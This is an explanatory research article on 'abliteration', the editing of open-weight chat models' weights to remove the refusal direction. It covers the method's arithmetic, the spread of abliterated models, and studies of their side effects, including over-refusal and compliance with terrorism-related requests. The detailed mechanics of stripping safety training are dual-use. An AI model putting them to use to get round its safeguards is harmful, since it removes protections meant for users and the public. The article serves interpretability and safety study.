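# Removing the refusal direction from language models, and what else changes

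## What refusal is, and what an abliterated model is

A refusal is a chat model's reply that it will not do what the user asked. Companies train chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama to refuse harmful requests. An abliterated model is a copy of such a model whose internal numbers (its weights) someone has edited so that it mostly stops refusing. Thousands of these copies exist, and their makers often describe them as the original model with only the refusals removed. Whether that description is accurate depends on how the model produces refusals and what else the edit changes.

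### How a chat model comes to refuse

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Its developer runs a huge amount of writing through it and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it gives high probability to whatever word or piece of a word comes next. The result is called a pretrained model, and it only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write five more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. It has no consistent tendency to refuse requests.

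The developer then trains the model further, in a step called fine-tuning. In some of this training, the model learns to imitate sample replies. In other parts, people or another model judge which of two replies is better, and the training makes the better one more likely. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes fine-tuning as having two aims, to make the model helpful with innocuous requests and to make it refuse harmful or inappropriate ones. The same rounds of training serve both aims and adjust the same weights.

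Models sometimes refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one (over-refusal), and they sometimes comply with a harmful request because of how the user words it. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, measured the second failure in a pilot that he describes in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. His team graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The models refused outright in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent they gave a warning and then supplied the content, which does not count as refusal in this report. When the team kept the technical content of a request the same and changed only the stated reason, from an openly harmful purpose to research, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the team's list, and each test was a single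 question and answer.

Changing the stated reason changed the models' disposition, which is what they tend to do, but not their capability, which is what they are able to do. Their knowledge of chemistry or logistics stayed the same. Similarly, a model set up as a maths tutor may be able to solve a pupil's equation but reply only with hints. Refusal training works mainly on disposition. It teaches the model to withhold knowledge, much of which stays in the weights.

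### Open weights

Only someone who has a model's weights can edit them. Users can reach a closed model, such as Claude or the models behind ChatGPT, only through the developer's service, so the developer can monitor how they use it and can change or withdraw it. Anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times report, notes that outsiders cannot easily abliterate closed models because they have no access to the models' internals.

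According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November 2025, the capabilities of open-weight models trailed those of the leading closed models by less than a year, and the gap had been shrinking.

### A concept as a direction

Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one, a list of numbers with several thousand entries in a mid-sized model. The vector starts as a fixed code for the token, and each layer of the model in turn reads it and adds to it. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP does further computation at the token's own position. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The running vector for each token is called the residual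 stream. Later layers get the results of earlier ones only through the residual stream, so it is the obvious place to look for the model's representation of anything.

Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, or an arrow from the corner of the sheet to that point. Four thousand numbers specify an arrow in a space of four thousand dimensions, and the arithmetic is the same. A direction is the way such an arrow points, regardless of its length. A common hypothesis is that models represent many concepts as directions. The further a token's vector extends along the direction for positive sentiment, for example, the more strongly that concept is present at that point in the text. Arditi and colleagues recount that by mid-2024 researchers had reported directions for sentiment, humour, truth and the language of a text, among others.

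Directional ablation sets a vector's component along one direction to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The first step is to compute a dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors' first entries together, then their second entries, and so on, and adding the results. If one of the vectors has length one, the dot product is the distance that the other extends along it. Multiplying this length-one direction by the dot product gives the projection, which is the part of the other vector that lies along the direction. Ablation subtracts the projection from the vector. For example, the vector (5, 0) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, have a dot product of 3, so the projection is (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting it from the original vector leaves (3.2, −2.4), whose dot product with the direction is zero.

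The subtraction can also change how strongly the vector represents other concepts. If a second concept lies along (1, 0), the vector extends 5 units in that direction before the subtraction and 3.2 afterwards, because that direction is not at right angles to the removed one. For a concept along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the removed direction, the value is 4 both before and after. Even then the model may behave differently, since every later layer computes with the altered vector.

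### Abliterated models and their spread

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in 13 open chat models depends largely on one direction in the residual stream, called the refusal direction. One can remove this direction from the model's activations at every step as it runs, or edit the weights once so that no layer adds anything along it, and save the result. An abliterated model is an open-weight model saved with this weight edit. It runs like any other model, and people can use it without knowing how it was made.

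*On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) traces the word "abliteration" to a developer called FailSpy, who combined "ablation" and "obliteration" in 2024. One of FailSpy's early releases was an edited version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. In the *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card*, FailSpy says the model is "tuned in all other respects the same" as the original, but includes a "quirkiness awareness notice" asking users to report odd behaviour so that side effects can be identified. FailSpy also warns that the model may still lecture users about ethics.

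Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models by May 2026, against about 600 in 2024, according to an NPR report, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Other counts aren't directly comparable, because they cover "uncensored" models of every kind, including those whose makers removed refusals by further training. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on the site. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 from January 2024 to early March 2026, excluding copies. Other people had compressed and reposted each original 2.4 times on average, usually so that it would fit on an ordinary computer, and the total with these copies and some related files was 12,360. The number of models that are abliterated in the strict sense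 is uncertain, because 10a Labs used a language model to sort the search results without a human check on its accuracy, and a fifth of the originals gave no sign of the technique used. There is much less doubt that uncensored models are growing in number. 10a Labs estimates that makers produced about 89 originals a month before November 2025, when software that automates abliteration began to spread, and about 338 a month afterwards.

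People no longer need a powerful enough computer of their own to run an abliterated model. At the end of August 2026, a Palo Alto start-up called Abliteration released a hosted model, which customers use over the internet. Gizmodo reported that the model builds on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai. The company's page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, was already offering paid access in January, though some coverage treated the August release as the launch of the service.

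The company says its service is for security work, such as imitating attackers to test defences and trying out software agents on tasks that other models refuse. Some security firms find this valuable, while others would rather fine-tune a model themselves, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. A researcher told NPR that police forces might use an altered model to simulate a terrorist attack. Many ordinary users want fewer refusals of harmless requests, and some object on principle to a handful of companies deciding what a model may discuss. Abliteration appeals to researchers because it lets them compare a model with an edited copy designed to differ in only one respect.

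The worry about misuse is that the edit removes a barrier for everyone who downloads the file, and nobody can see what they do with it. Hadley's pilot included two models that third parties had stripped of their safety training. They complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests for help with terrorism. 10a Labs also used the same unchecked sorting on 1,643 published applications built on uncensored models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. Evidence about actual users is thinner. WXXI News cites a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" AI, and a post on a cybercrime forum that recommended abliteration software to somebody planning scam calls.

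### What else might change

Both the uses of abliterated models and the worry about them tend to assume that the edit removes refusal and leaves the model otherwise intact. Refusal may instead be tied to other dispositions that change with it. Arditi and colleagues claimed "minimal effect on other capabilities", but a model could keep every capability while its tendencies shifted. Hadley, in CTC Sentinel, denies that the edit is "a clean excision" and writes that abliterated models can behave quite differently from the originals. One AI safety expert has gone further and likened them to "sociopaths".

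An off-target effect is a change that the edit causes in behaviour other than refusal. There is some reason to expect such effects, because the training that produces refusals also shapes a model's politeness, caution and readiness to admit ignorance, and "I can't help with that" resembles "I don't know". But a model has thousands of dimensions, so dispositions that arise in the same training need not lie along the same direction. Researchers can look for off-target effects by giving the original and edited models the same harmless questions and comparing the replies.

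Knowledge and reasoning are capabilities, and tests with known answers can measure them. Helpfulness is how well a reply serves a legitimate request. It is partly a disposition, because it depends on effort and completeness as well as skill.

Truthfulness is how often a model's statements are true. Honesty is whether its statements match what it represents as true, so a false statement can still be honest. Kazakhstan called its capital Nur-Sultan from 2019 until 2022, when it restored the name Astana. A model whose training text ends in 2021 will name Nur-Sultan as the capital today, which is false but honest. If a newer model has the current name stored but still answers Nur-Sultan, its answer is both false and dishonest. A test that only marks answers right or wrong would score both answers the same, so measuring honesty requires independent evidence of what a model represents as true.

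Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80 percent confidence, about 80 of them are correct. Abstention is declining to answer because the question is unclear or the answer is unknown. It can look just like refusal, but the reason for it is unrelated to harm. Persona is the character a model presents, including its tone and how it describes itself.

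## How refusal was traced to a single direction

In the winter of 2023–24, a small team in a training programme for AI safety researchers set out to find the "refusal circuit", the components inside a chat model that work together to produce a refusal. Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso ran the experiments, and Neel Nanda supervised them. Their preview of the work, posted in April 2024 as *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, reports that they found the rough outlines of a circuit but learned little from it. They then looked at what the components jointly wrote to the residual stream, rather than which components mattered, and this led them to the refusal direction.

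Their new hypothesis was that very different harmful requests all produce the same feature in the residual stream, and that the model refuses once this feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

Parts of this were already known. The preview credits Zou and colleagues with finding, in 2023, directions that separated harmful from harmless requests in the model Vicuna 13B. Adding such a direction raised refusals of harmless requests by 8 percentage points. The same year, Rimsky and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to find a refusal direction, but pushing a model away from it did not stop refusals in ordinary replies. Nobody had yet reported a direction whose removal stopped them. In a later comment under the preview, the project's supervisor says he did not expect the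 paper to be a big deal because he took it as standard wisdom that most concepts are single directions. Arditi and colleagues published the full version at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference.

### The difference in means

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, from five families: Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and 01.AI's Yi. Developers had trained some of these models to refuse by having them imitate sample replies, and others by using judgements about which of two replies was better. A result that holds for all 13 models is unlikely to come from one developer's training method.

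Software wraps the user's text in a fixed template before passing it to a chat model. The last few tokens of the template mark the end of the request and the start of the reply. These tokens are the same for every request, but when the model processes them, attention can bring in information from everything the user wrote. The reply begins immediately after them, so whatever leads the model to open with "I'm sorry" should be present there. The researchers ran harmful and harmless requests through each model and recorded the residual stream at these tokens.

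Take one layer and one of these tokens, and call the average vector μ for the harmful requests and ν for the harmless ones. The difference in means is

r = μ − ν.

Averaging over many requests removes most of what is specific to any one of them, such as whether a harmful request is about poison or fraud. The differences between the two sets as a whole remain. Harmfulness should account for much of this, but incidental differences can also contribute, for example if the harmful requests are more bluntly worded.

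Every combination of layer and token gives its own r, so the researchers had a long list of candidates for each model. They chose one by three criteria, using requests that they had kept aside:

- Removing the candidate had to stop the model from refusing harmful requests.
- Adding it had to make the model refuse harmless requests.
- Removing it had to change little else.

For the last criterion they used KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical. They compared the model's predictions for the first token of its reply to harmless requests before and after removing the candidate direction. A candidate that stopped refusals only by badly damaging the model would normally fail this check. Because the check covers only the first token, it can miss replies that start normally and get worse later. Young (2026),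 in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, found that a small first-token KL divergence did not rule out a loss of capability in the models he edited.

### Adding and removing the direction

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose a model has three numbers per token instead of several thousand, and that these average μ = (3, 4, 4) for harmful requests and ν = (1, 3, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is r = μ − ν = (2, 1, 2). Its length is √(2² + 1² + 2²) = 3, so dividing r by 3 gives a direction of length one, r̂ = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3).

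To remove the direction, the researchers used directional ablation. In symbols, it replaces each vector x with

x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x),

where r̂·x is the dot product. Suppose that a new harmful request produces x = (5, 2, 3). Its dot product with r̂ is 10/3 + 2/3 + 6/3 = 6, so it extends 6 units along the refusal direction. The projection is 6 times r̂, or (4, 2, 4), and subtracting it leaves x′ = (1, 0, −1). The dot product of x′ with r̂ is 2/3 + 0 − 2/3 = 0. Arditi and colleagues applied this step at every layer and every token, since a later layer could otherwise write the direction back into the stream.

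They added the direction using x′ = x + r, at every token but only at the layer where they had measured r. For example, a harmless request with the vector (1, 5, 1) extends 3 units along r̂. Adding r gives (3, 6, 3), which extends 6 units, as far as the average harmful request in this example. The request's text is the same, but its vector now resembles a harmful request's along r̂, and later layers process it like any other vector.

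Subtracting r from a typical harmful request would reverse this addition, returning the request's component along the direction to the harmless average of 3 units. Ablation sets that component to 0 for every request, including the harmless one, whose vector goes from (1, 5, 1) to (−1, 4, −1). An ablated model therefore also processes ordinary requests differently, unless harmless requests already averaged zero along the direction, which they need not do in real models. Young notes that the direction also carries part of the harmless average. The effect on behaviour depends on what later layers do with the missing component, which cannot be determined from the arithmetic alone.

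### Why editing the weights has the same effect

Ablating the refusal direction at run time gives the same result as the weight edit used to make abliterated models, but only run-time ablation needs software that intervenes at every layer.

Each attention or MLP block ends with a matrix, a rectangular table of weights, called W here. The block has computed some internal vector t, and W turns it into the vector Wt that the block adds to the residual stream. Wt is a weighted sum of the columns of W, and each column is as long as a vector in the residual stream. The edit ablates every column in the same way as x above:

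W′ = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW).

r̂ᵀW is the list of dot products between r̂ and each column of W. After the edit, every column has a zero component along r̂, so any weighted sum of the columns does too, whatever t is.

Suppose the stream contains (1, 0, −1), the ablated vector from before, and the next block would add (4, 3, −1). With run-time ablation, the block adds this vector and the stream becomes (5, 3, −2), which extends 3 units along r̂. Ablation then subtracts the component along r̂, (2, 1, 2), and leaves (3, 2, −4). With edited weights, the block's output already lacks that component, so the block adds (2, 2, −3) and the stream also becomes (3, 2, −4).

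The same edit applies to the fixed codes with which tokens enter the model, so the stream starts with no component along r̂. If the stream is identical under both procedures when it enters a block, the block computes the same t, and the stream is still identical when it leaves. The same reasoning then applies to each later block. Arditi and colleagues prove this in general, so their run-time ablation results also apply to a model saved with the edit.

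The proof assumes that the model adds Wt to the residual stream unchanged. Some newer models first multiply each entry of Wt by a different factor, which can give the vector a component along r̂ again. Young notes that in these models, part of the removed direction still reaches the residual stream.

### Blocking refusal and causing it

For the main test of removal, Arditi and colleagues used 100 harmful requests that they had not used to find the direction. The requests came from a public benchmark that covers ten kinds of harm, including fraud, harassment and malware. The researchers checked each reply for typical refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI assistant", and had a separate model classify it as safe or unsafe. They needed both checks because a damaged model might produce nonsense, which contains no refusal phrase but isn't compliance either.

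Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the requests. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals and made unsafe replies common in all 13 models. In the second test, the researchers gave the models 100 harmless requests and added r, and the models refused many of them. In an example from the preview, Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning, saying that doing so "would be unethical and potentially harmful".

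The two tests are stronger evidence than a correlation that the direction causes refusal. Harmful and harmless requests probably differ along many directions, and a model might not use most of them. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations, could detect harmful requests from one of these unused directions. Refusals stop when the refusal direction is removed, which is evidence that the model needs it to refuse. Adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, which is evidence that its presence is enough to cause refusal. In the paper's terms, one direction "mediates" refusal, which means that a harmful request affects the reply through that direction.

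The researchers selected the direction for its ability both to block refusal and to cause it. They selected it using different requests from those in the final tests, which guards against a fluke, but its success in causing refusal is still less surprising. The preview provides better evidence, because the team had selected those directions only for their success in blocking refusal and found that they also caused it.

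The edit doesn't seem to work just by stopping a model from writing phrases such as "I cannot help with that". Arditi and colleagues found that an edited model could still produce standard refusal phrases when a harmless task called for them. The unsafe replies also suggest this, since a model that had lost only its stock phrases could have refused in other words.

Some evidence suggests that the direction also contributes to refusal in unedited models. Attackers can sometimes get past refusals by adding apparently meaningless text to the end of a harmful request. In the smallest Qwen model, the researchers found that one such addition sharply reduced the component along the refusal direction. The attention heads (the separate units within attention) that normally contributed most to this component now drew on the added text and much less on the request. This result comes from one string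 in one model, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't establish how such attacks work in general.

These experiments don't establish whether the direction represents refusal or something that comes before it, such as the harmfulness of a request. If it represented harmfulness, adding it would still cause refusals, and removing it would still stop them, because the later layers would have no information that the request was harmful. Another of the paper's findings makes this reading more plausible. When the researchers looked for the chat models' directions in the pretrained versions, which had not yet learned to refuse, they found that harmful and harmless requests already differed along them. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have linked refusal to a distinction that the model had picked up from ordinary text, and the model may well use that distinction for other things.

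The edited models scored close to the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, but lower on TruthfulQA.

### The effect of a system prompt

A system prompt is text that a chat model's operator puts before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to reply safely and not to produce harmful or illegal content. Arditi and colleagues tested edited models on a second benchmark of harmful requests, with and without their default system prompts. They measured the attack success rate, the share of requests for which a classifier judged that the model had supplied the harmful content. For the edited Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the rate was 79.9 percent without the system prompt and 22.6 percent with it.

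The weights were the same both times, so something outside the part that the edit removes must also contribute to refusals. One likely explanation is that the edited model still follows instructions, including a system prompt that forbids harmful content. This fits earlier work described in the preview, in which Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that system prompts barely changed how models separate harmful from harmless requests, but shifted the models' activations in a different direction that influenced refusal more directly.

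The larger Llama 2 models showed a similar gap, but the system prompt made little difference to the edited Qwen models. Test results for an abliterated model can therefore vary widely depending on the system prompt, which its user may never see. The system prompt offers little protection against misuse of a downloaded model, since anyone who runs the model can leave the prompt out.

### What the researchers left open

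Arditi and colleagues use the name "refusal direction" for convenience and make no claim about what the direction means. It might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing that people have a word for. They also don't know in detail how a model computes the direction from the text of a request, or how later layers turn it into a refusal.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" describes its method of finding the direction as heuristic and probably not the best available. The difference in means depends on the requests used to compute it, and the choice among candidate directions depends on the selection criteria. The paper is therefore presented as showing that such a direction exists, and it leaves the best way of extracting it to others. A direction found this way may also contain part of some other concept. Ablation would then remove that part too, even though a cleaner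 method might have left it alone. An off-target effect in an abliterated model could therefore come either from a real link between refusal and another behaviour or from an imprecise measurement of the direction.

The experiments show that removing one direction is enough to stop most refusals, but not that a model has only one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes four distinct directions that produce refusals in different styles.

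The researchers warned that the finding might not hold for larger models, the leading closed models or future ones. Outsiders still cannot inspect the internals of closed models. Open-weight models have changed a good deal since 2024, and researchers have tested some of the newer ones.

### Reasoning models

The 13 models in the original study begin their reply as soon as the request ends. Reasoning models first write out their working, called a chain of thought, which can run to many paragraphs, so there are many more points at which the outcome could change between refusal and compliance. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) looked for those points in four open models with 7 to 20 billion weights.

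Researchers collected 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, had each model write five chains of thought for each one, and generated five replies from each chain. Replies to the same request often varied between chains, while replies from the same chain mostly agreed, so the outcome was often not fixed before the reasoning began. In one model, the outcome on some requests depended on the first sentence of the chain, and two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could consistently lead to opposite results. In another, the outcome was settled more gradually.

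Yamaguchi and colleagues then repeated the difference-in-means method. They measured one direction at the end of the request, as in the original study, and another across the chain of thought. The two were not very similar, which suggests that more than one direction contributes to refusal in these models. Removing either direction increased compliance in all four models. On 24 requests that every model had always refused, average compliance scores after removal ranged from about 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the model and the direction, where 1 means full and convincing compliance.

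The researchers conclude that ablation works less reliably on reasoning models than on the earlier kind. However, a score below 1 can reflect either a refusal or a poor answer, because the scoring also penalises vague replies and gives zero to unfinished ones. In the worst case, about 40 percent of one model's outputs failed, some because the reasoning went in circles or turned into gibberish. Almost all the outputs it finished were compliant, so the edit had removed refusal but also damaged the model. Scores on harmless reasoning tests mostly fell too, typically by 5 to 30 percent of their original value. In these four models, one direction still strongly influenced refusal, but removing it affected other behaviour more than it had in the 2024 study.

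### Newer releases

Some developers of abliteration software report that the original technique often fails on recent models. In 2026, Young tested a version of this claim on five pairs of open models, each with an older and a newer release. He edited all of them by several methods under the same limits, then used another language model to judge how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused.

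Whether newer models were harder to edit depended on the model family and the method. After editing with direction-based methods, the newer release in one pair still refused 37 percentage points more of the requests than the older one, while in another pair it refused about one point fewer. A method that does not rely on directions gave a different pattern, and in one pair the newer release refused far less often after editing than the older one.

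Several of the differences are uncertain. Before any edit, three of the five newer models had refusal rates 13 to 18 points higher than their predecessors, which accounts for some of the refusals that remained afterwards. Repeating the same edit could also change the result by several points, and Young edited most of the models only once with each method. Some comparisons changed when he used a different set of harmful requests. Counting refusals by searching replies for refusal phrases gave a figure that differed from the judge's by an average of 7 points per model, in either direction.

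A newer model may keep refusing after the edit for reasons other than representing refusal in a more complicated way. Its developer may have trained it to refuse even when the direction is missing, which researchers have shown can work. Its architecture may let part of the direction through, as in models that rescale each block's output. Young tested this explanation by adjusting one of the removal methods to account for the rescaling. The correction reduced the remaining refusal in all four such models, and more in the newer model of each pair, but in one of the two pairs most of the gap between the older and newer model remained. Later layers may also compensate for what the edit removed. Young did not measure this compensation or how training had produced refusal in his models.

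## What else the refusal direction carries

Arditi and colleagues left open what their direction represents and whether other directions could also control refusal. Later studies have examined both questions, and their results are relevant to what other behaviour removing the direction is likely to change.

Researchers compare directions by their cosine, which is the dot product of two directions of length one. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. With 4,000 dimensions, their cosine is usually within 0.03 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.2 is unlikely to be chance.

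### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by adjusting a random direction in small steps instead of averaging activations. They had three goals. Adding the direction should make the model refuse harmless requests, removing it should make the model answer harmful ones, and removing it should leave replies to harmless requests nearly unchanged. The last goal resembles the KL divergence check in the 2024 study, but they used it to adjust the direction, and it covered about 30 tokens instead of one.

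They then searched for groups of directions they call cones. A cone is built from several directions at right angles to each other and contains every mixture of them in which no direction has a negative share. A cone built from two directions looks like the corner of a sheet of paper, with the two edges and everything between them. The researchers drew 256 directions from each cone and removed them one at a time to test whether each controlled refusal. They found cones built from up to five directions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In larger cones, more of the sampled directions had little effect, and this decline was steeper in small models, possibly because they have fewer numbers to represent each token. The smallest Qwen model in the study has 1,536 per token and the largest has 5,120.

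Two directions at right angles can still affect each other once the model runs. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means. When they removed it, activations in later layers extended less far along the difference in means. Removing the difference in means likewise reduced how far they extended along the other direction. The subtraction doesn't change anything at right angles to the removed direction, so this change must come from the later layers.

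The researchers responded with a stricter test, which counts two directions as representationally independent if removing one does not change how strongly the other appears in the activations at any layer. Several refusal directions passed. Those found later in the search had weaker effects on refusal, but still much stronger effects than a random direction. In a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, removing several of them together had more effect than removing one.

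The paper concludes that several independent mechanisms drive refusal, but the directions it found could instead be separate inputs to one decision. Suppose a model refuses whenever its readings along three perpendicular directions add up to more than 10, and a harmful request gives readings of 5, 4 and 3. The sum is 12, so the model refuses. Removing any one direction leaves a sum of 7, 8 or 9, so the model complies. Removing one direction doesn't change the other two readings, but the model still makes a single decision based on the sum of all three. The paper also acknowledges that its search may have favoured similar mechanisms because it used the same target replies throughout. The researchers had produced those replies by removing or adding the difference in means.

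### Harmfulness and refusal

Refusal and harmfulness are hard to tell apart, because a well-behaved model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines cases where the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

They recorded the residual stream of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the template that follows it. At each token, they computed separate averages for harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the vectors for the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused. At the end of the request, vectors grouped mainly by harmfulness, so harmful requests that the model went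 on to answer still resembled those it refused. At the end of the template, vectors grouped by whether the model refused, so harmless requests that it was about to refuse resembled the harmful ones it refused.

The models also refused less often when the researchers left out the template tokens after the request. In Llama 3, refusals of one set of harmful requests fell from 96 to 59 percent. Much of the decision to refuse therefore seems to form at these tokens, where Arditi and colleagues measured their direction. Their direction is probably closer to refusal than to harmfulness.

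Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the cosine between them averaged about 0.1, compared with 0.57 between the refusal direction and the vectors of requests that the model refused. Adding either direction to harmless requests could produce refusals. The harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94 percent of harmless requests, but it was much less effective in the other two models.

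To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not, so recognising harm called for an agreeable answer. On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction moved the answers from "No" towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction turned "Certainly" into "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

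This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't affect the model's judgement of harm. "No" is a typical word of refusal, so adding the refusal direction may make the word more likely regardless of what the model has concluded about the request. Subtracting the direction from harmless requests did tend to produce "Certainly", even though the requests were no more harmful than before.

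If harmfulness and refusal are separate, an abliterated model may still represent a request as harmful but not refuse it. Two other results from the paper support this indirectly, since neither comes from ablation. Some jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high, although persuasive rewording sometimes lowered both. Fine-tuning models to comply with harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal almost unchanged.

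### Kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 sets of requests and counts abstention as a kind of refusal. Six sets concern harm, inappropriate topics or professional advice. Two contain requests that the model cannot fulfill or that assume it has a body, two contain requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer, and one contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

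For each set, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In the Gemma model, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for harmful or inappropriate requests were more similar to each other than to those for impossible or incomplete ones. This fits another of Zhao and colleagues' results, that refusal directions are similar across types of harm.

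The researchers then added each direction while the models replied to 200 test requests, half of them harmless. As they added more of any direction, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. At the highest strength, most directions made the models refuse nearly everything. Differences between directions can't be seen once a model refuses every request, so their similar effects at lower strengths are more informative. Even there, the directions for impossible and incomplete requests took effect somewhat more gradually.

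The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. Those derived from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human. Those from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion, and several of those from harmful requests made it warn about safety or the law.

To find out why such different directions had similar effects, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation vector down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active in every kind of refusal, while others appeared in only one or a few kinds. The 11 directions could then be different mixtures of a shared core, which would affect whether the model refuses, and more specialised parts, which would affect how it words the refusal.

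Removing a direction was more selective than adding one. Without the safety direction, the models stopped making most safety refusals, but they still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests that were impossible or incomplete or had no definite answer. Other components must contribute to these remaining refusals, so an abliterated model may keep some of its tendency to abstain.

### The wording of refusals

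Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested the effect on wording more closely in the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2. They used two kinds of requests that the model declines, harmful ones and ones about the model itself, such as a request for its system prompt. One direction separated harmful requests from ordinary questions, and a second separated requests about the model from ordinary questions. The cosine between them was 0.25. The difference in means between harmful requests and ordinary questions, computed as in the 2024 study, had a cosine of 0.68 with the first direction and 0.24 with the second.

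When the researchers added this difference in means to requests about the model itself, the model still declined more than 80 percent of them, but in different words. Expressions such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. Asked for its safety guidelines, the model introduced itself as an AI assistant before the change and said it would not assist in illegal or harmful activities after it. The reverse experiment, adding the direction for requests about the model to harmful requests, had a smaller effect. Phrases such as "language model" rose from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens.

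The difference in means carries more than the decision to refuse, since it also influences the wording of refusals the model would have given anyway. Changes in wording can also distort counts of refusals. In another test, Khindkar and Povarova removed features associated with requests about the model. Refusals of these requests fell from 100 to 35 percent when counted by a phrase-based classifier, but compliance changed little when a language model judged the replies, because many formal refusals had become evasions.

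The study used ten prompts of each kind to find the directions, and ten to twenty to test most effects. With so few examples in 3,584 dimensions, a classifier can always find a direction that separates two sets, so the exact cosines between the directions are uncertain. The change in wording is better supported, because it appeared in all ten test replies at the greatest strength, random directions did not produce it, and a smaller Gemma model showed a weaker version.

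### Contradiction or refinement

The newer studies contradict the title of the 2024 paper more than its experiments. They also rely on single directions that can both block and cause refusal, and Wollschläger and colleagues reject only the claim that there is just one such direction. The work on harmfulness and on different kinds of refusal changes how the direction should be interpreted. The difference in means can contain part of the wording as well as the decision to refuse.

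Abliteration removes a particular direction from a model, so its side effects depend on what else overlapped with that direction, even if the model had other routes to refusal. The number of refusal directions therefore matters less for side effects than it may seem.

### How removal reaches another trait

Suppose that a later layer reads some trait, such as truthfulness, readiness to abstain or an aspect of persona, as the dot product of a token's vector x with a direction t of length one. Before ablation, the reading is t·x. Ablation replaces x with x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x), so the reading becomes

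t·x′ = t·x − (t·r̂)(r̂·x).

The change is therefore −(t·r̂)(r̂·x), where t·r̂ is the cosine between the trait's direction and the refusal direction, and r̂·x is how far the vector extends along the refusal direction. If the vector extends 10 units, the reading falls by 2 when the cosine is 0.2 and rises by 2 when it is −0.2. The vectors for harmful requests usually extend further along r̂, so the direct effect should be largest for them, but the reading also changes for any other request whose vector has a component along r̂.

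If a trait's direction t is a unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to the refusal direction r̂, removing r̂ leaves t with a length of √(1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.98, or 98 percent of the original. A probe can therefore still find the trait after the edit, even though the model's behaviour has changed.

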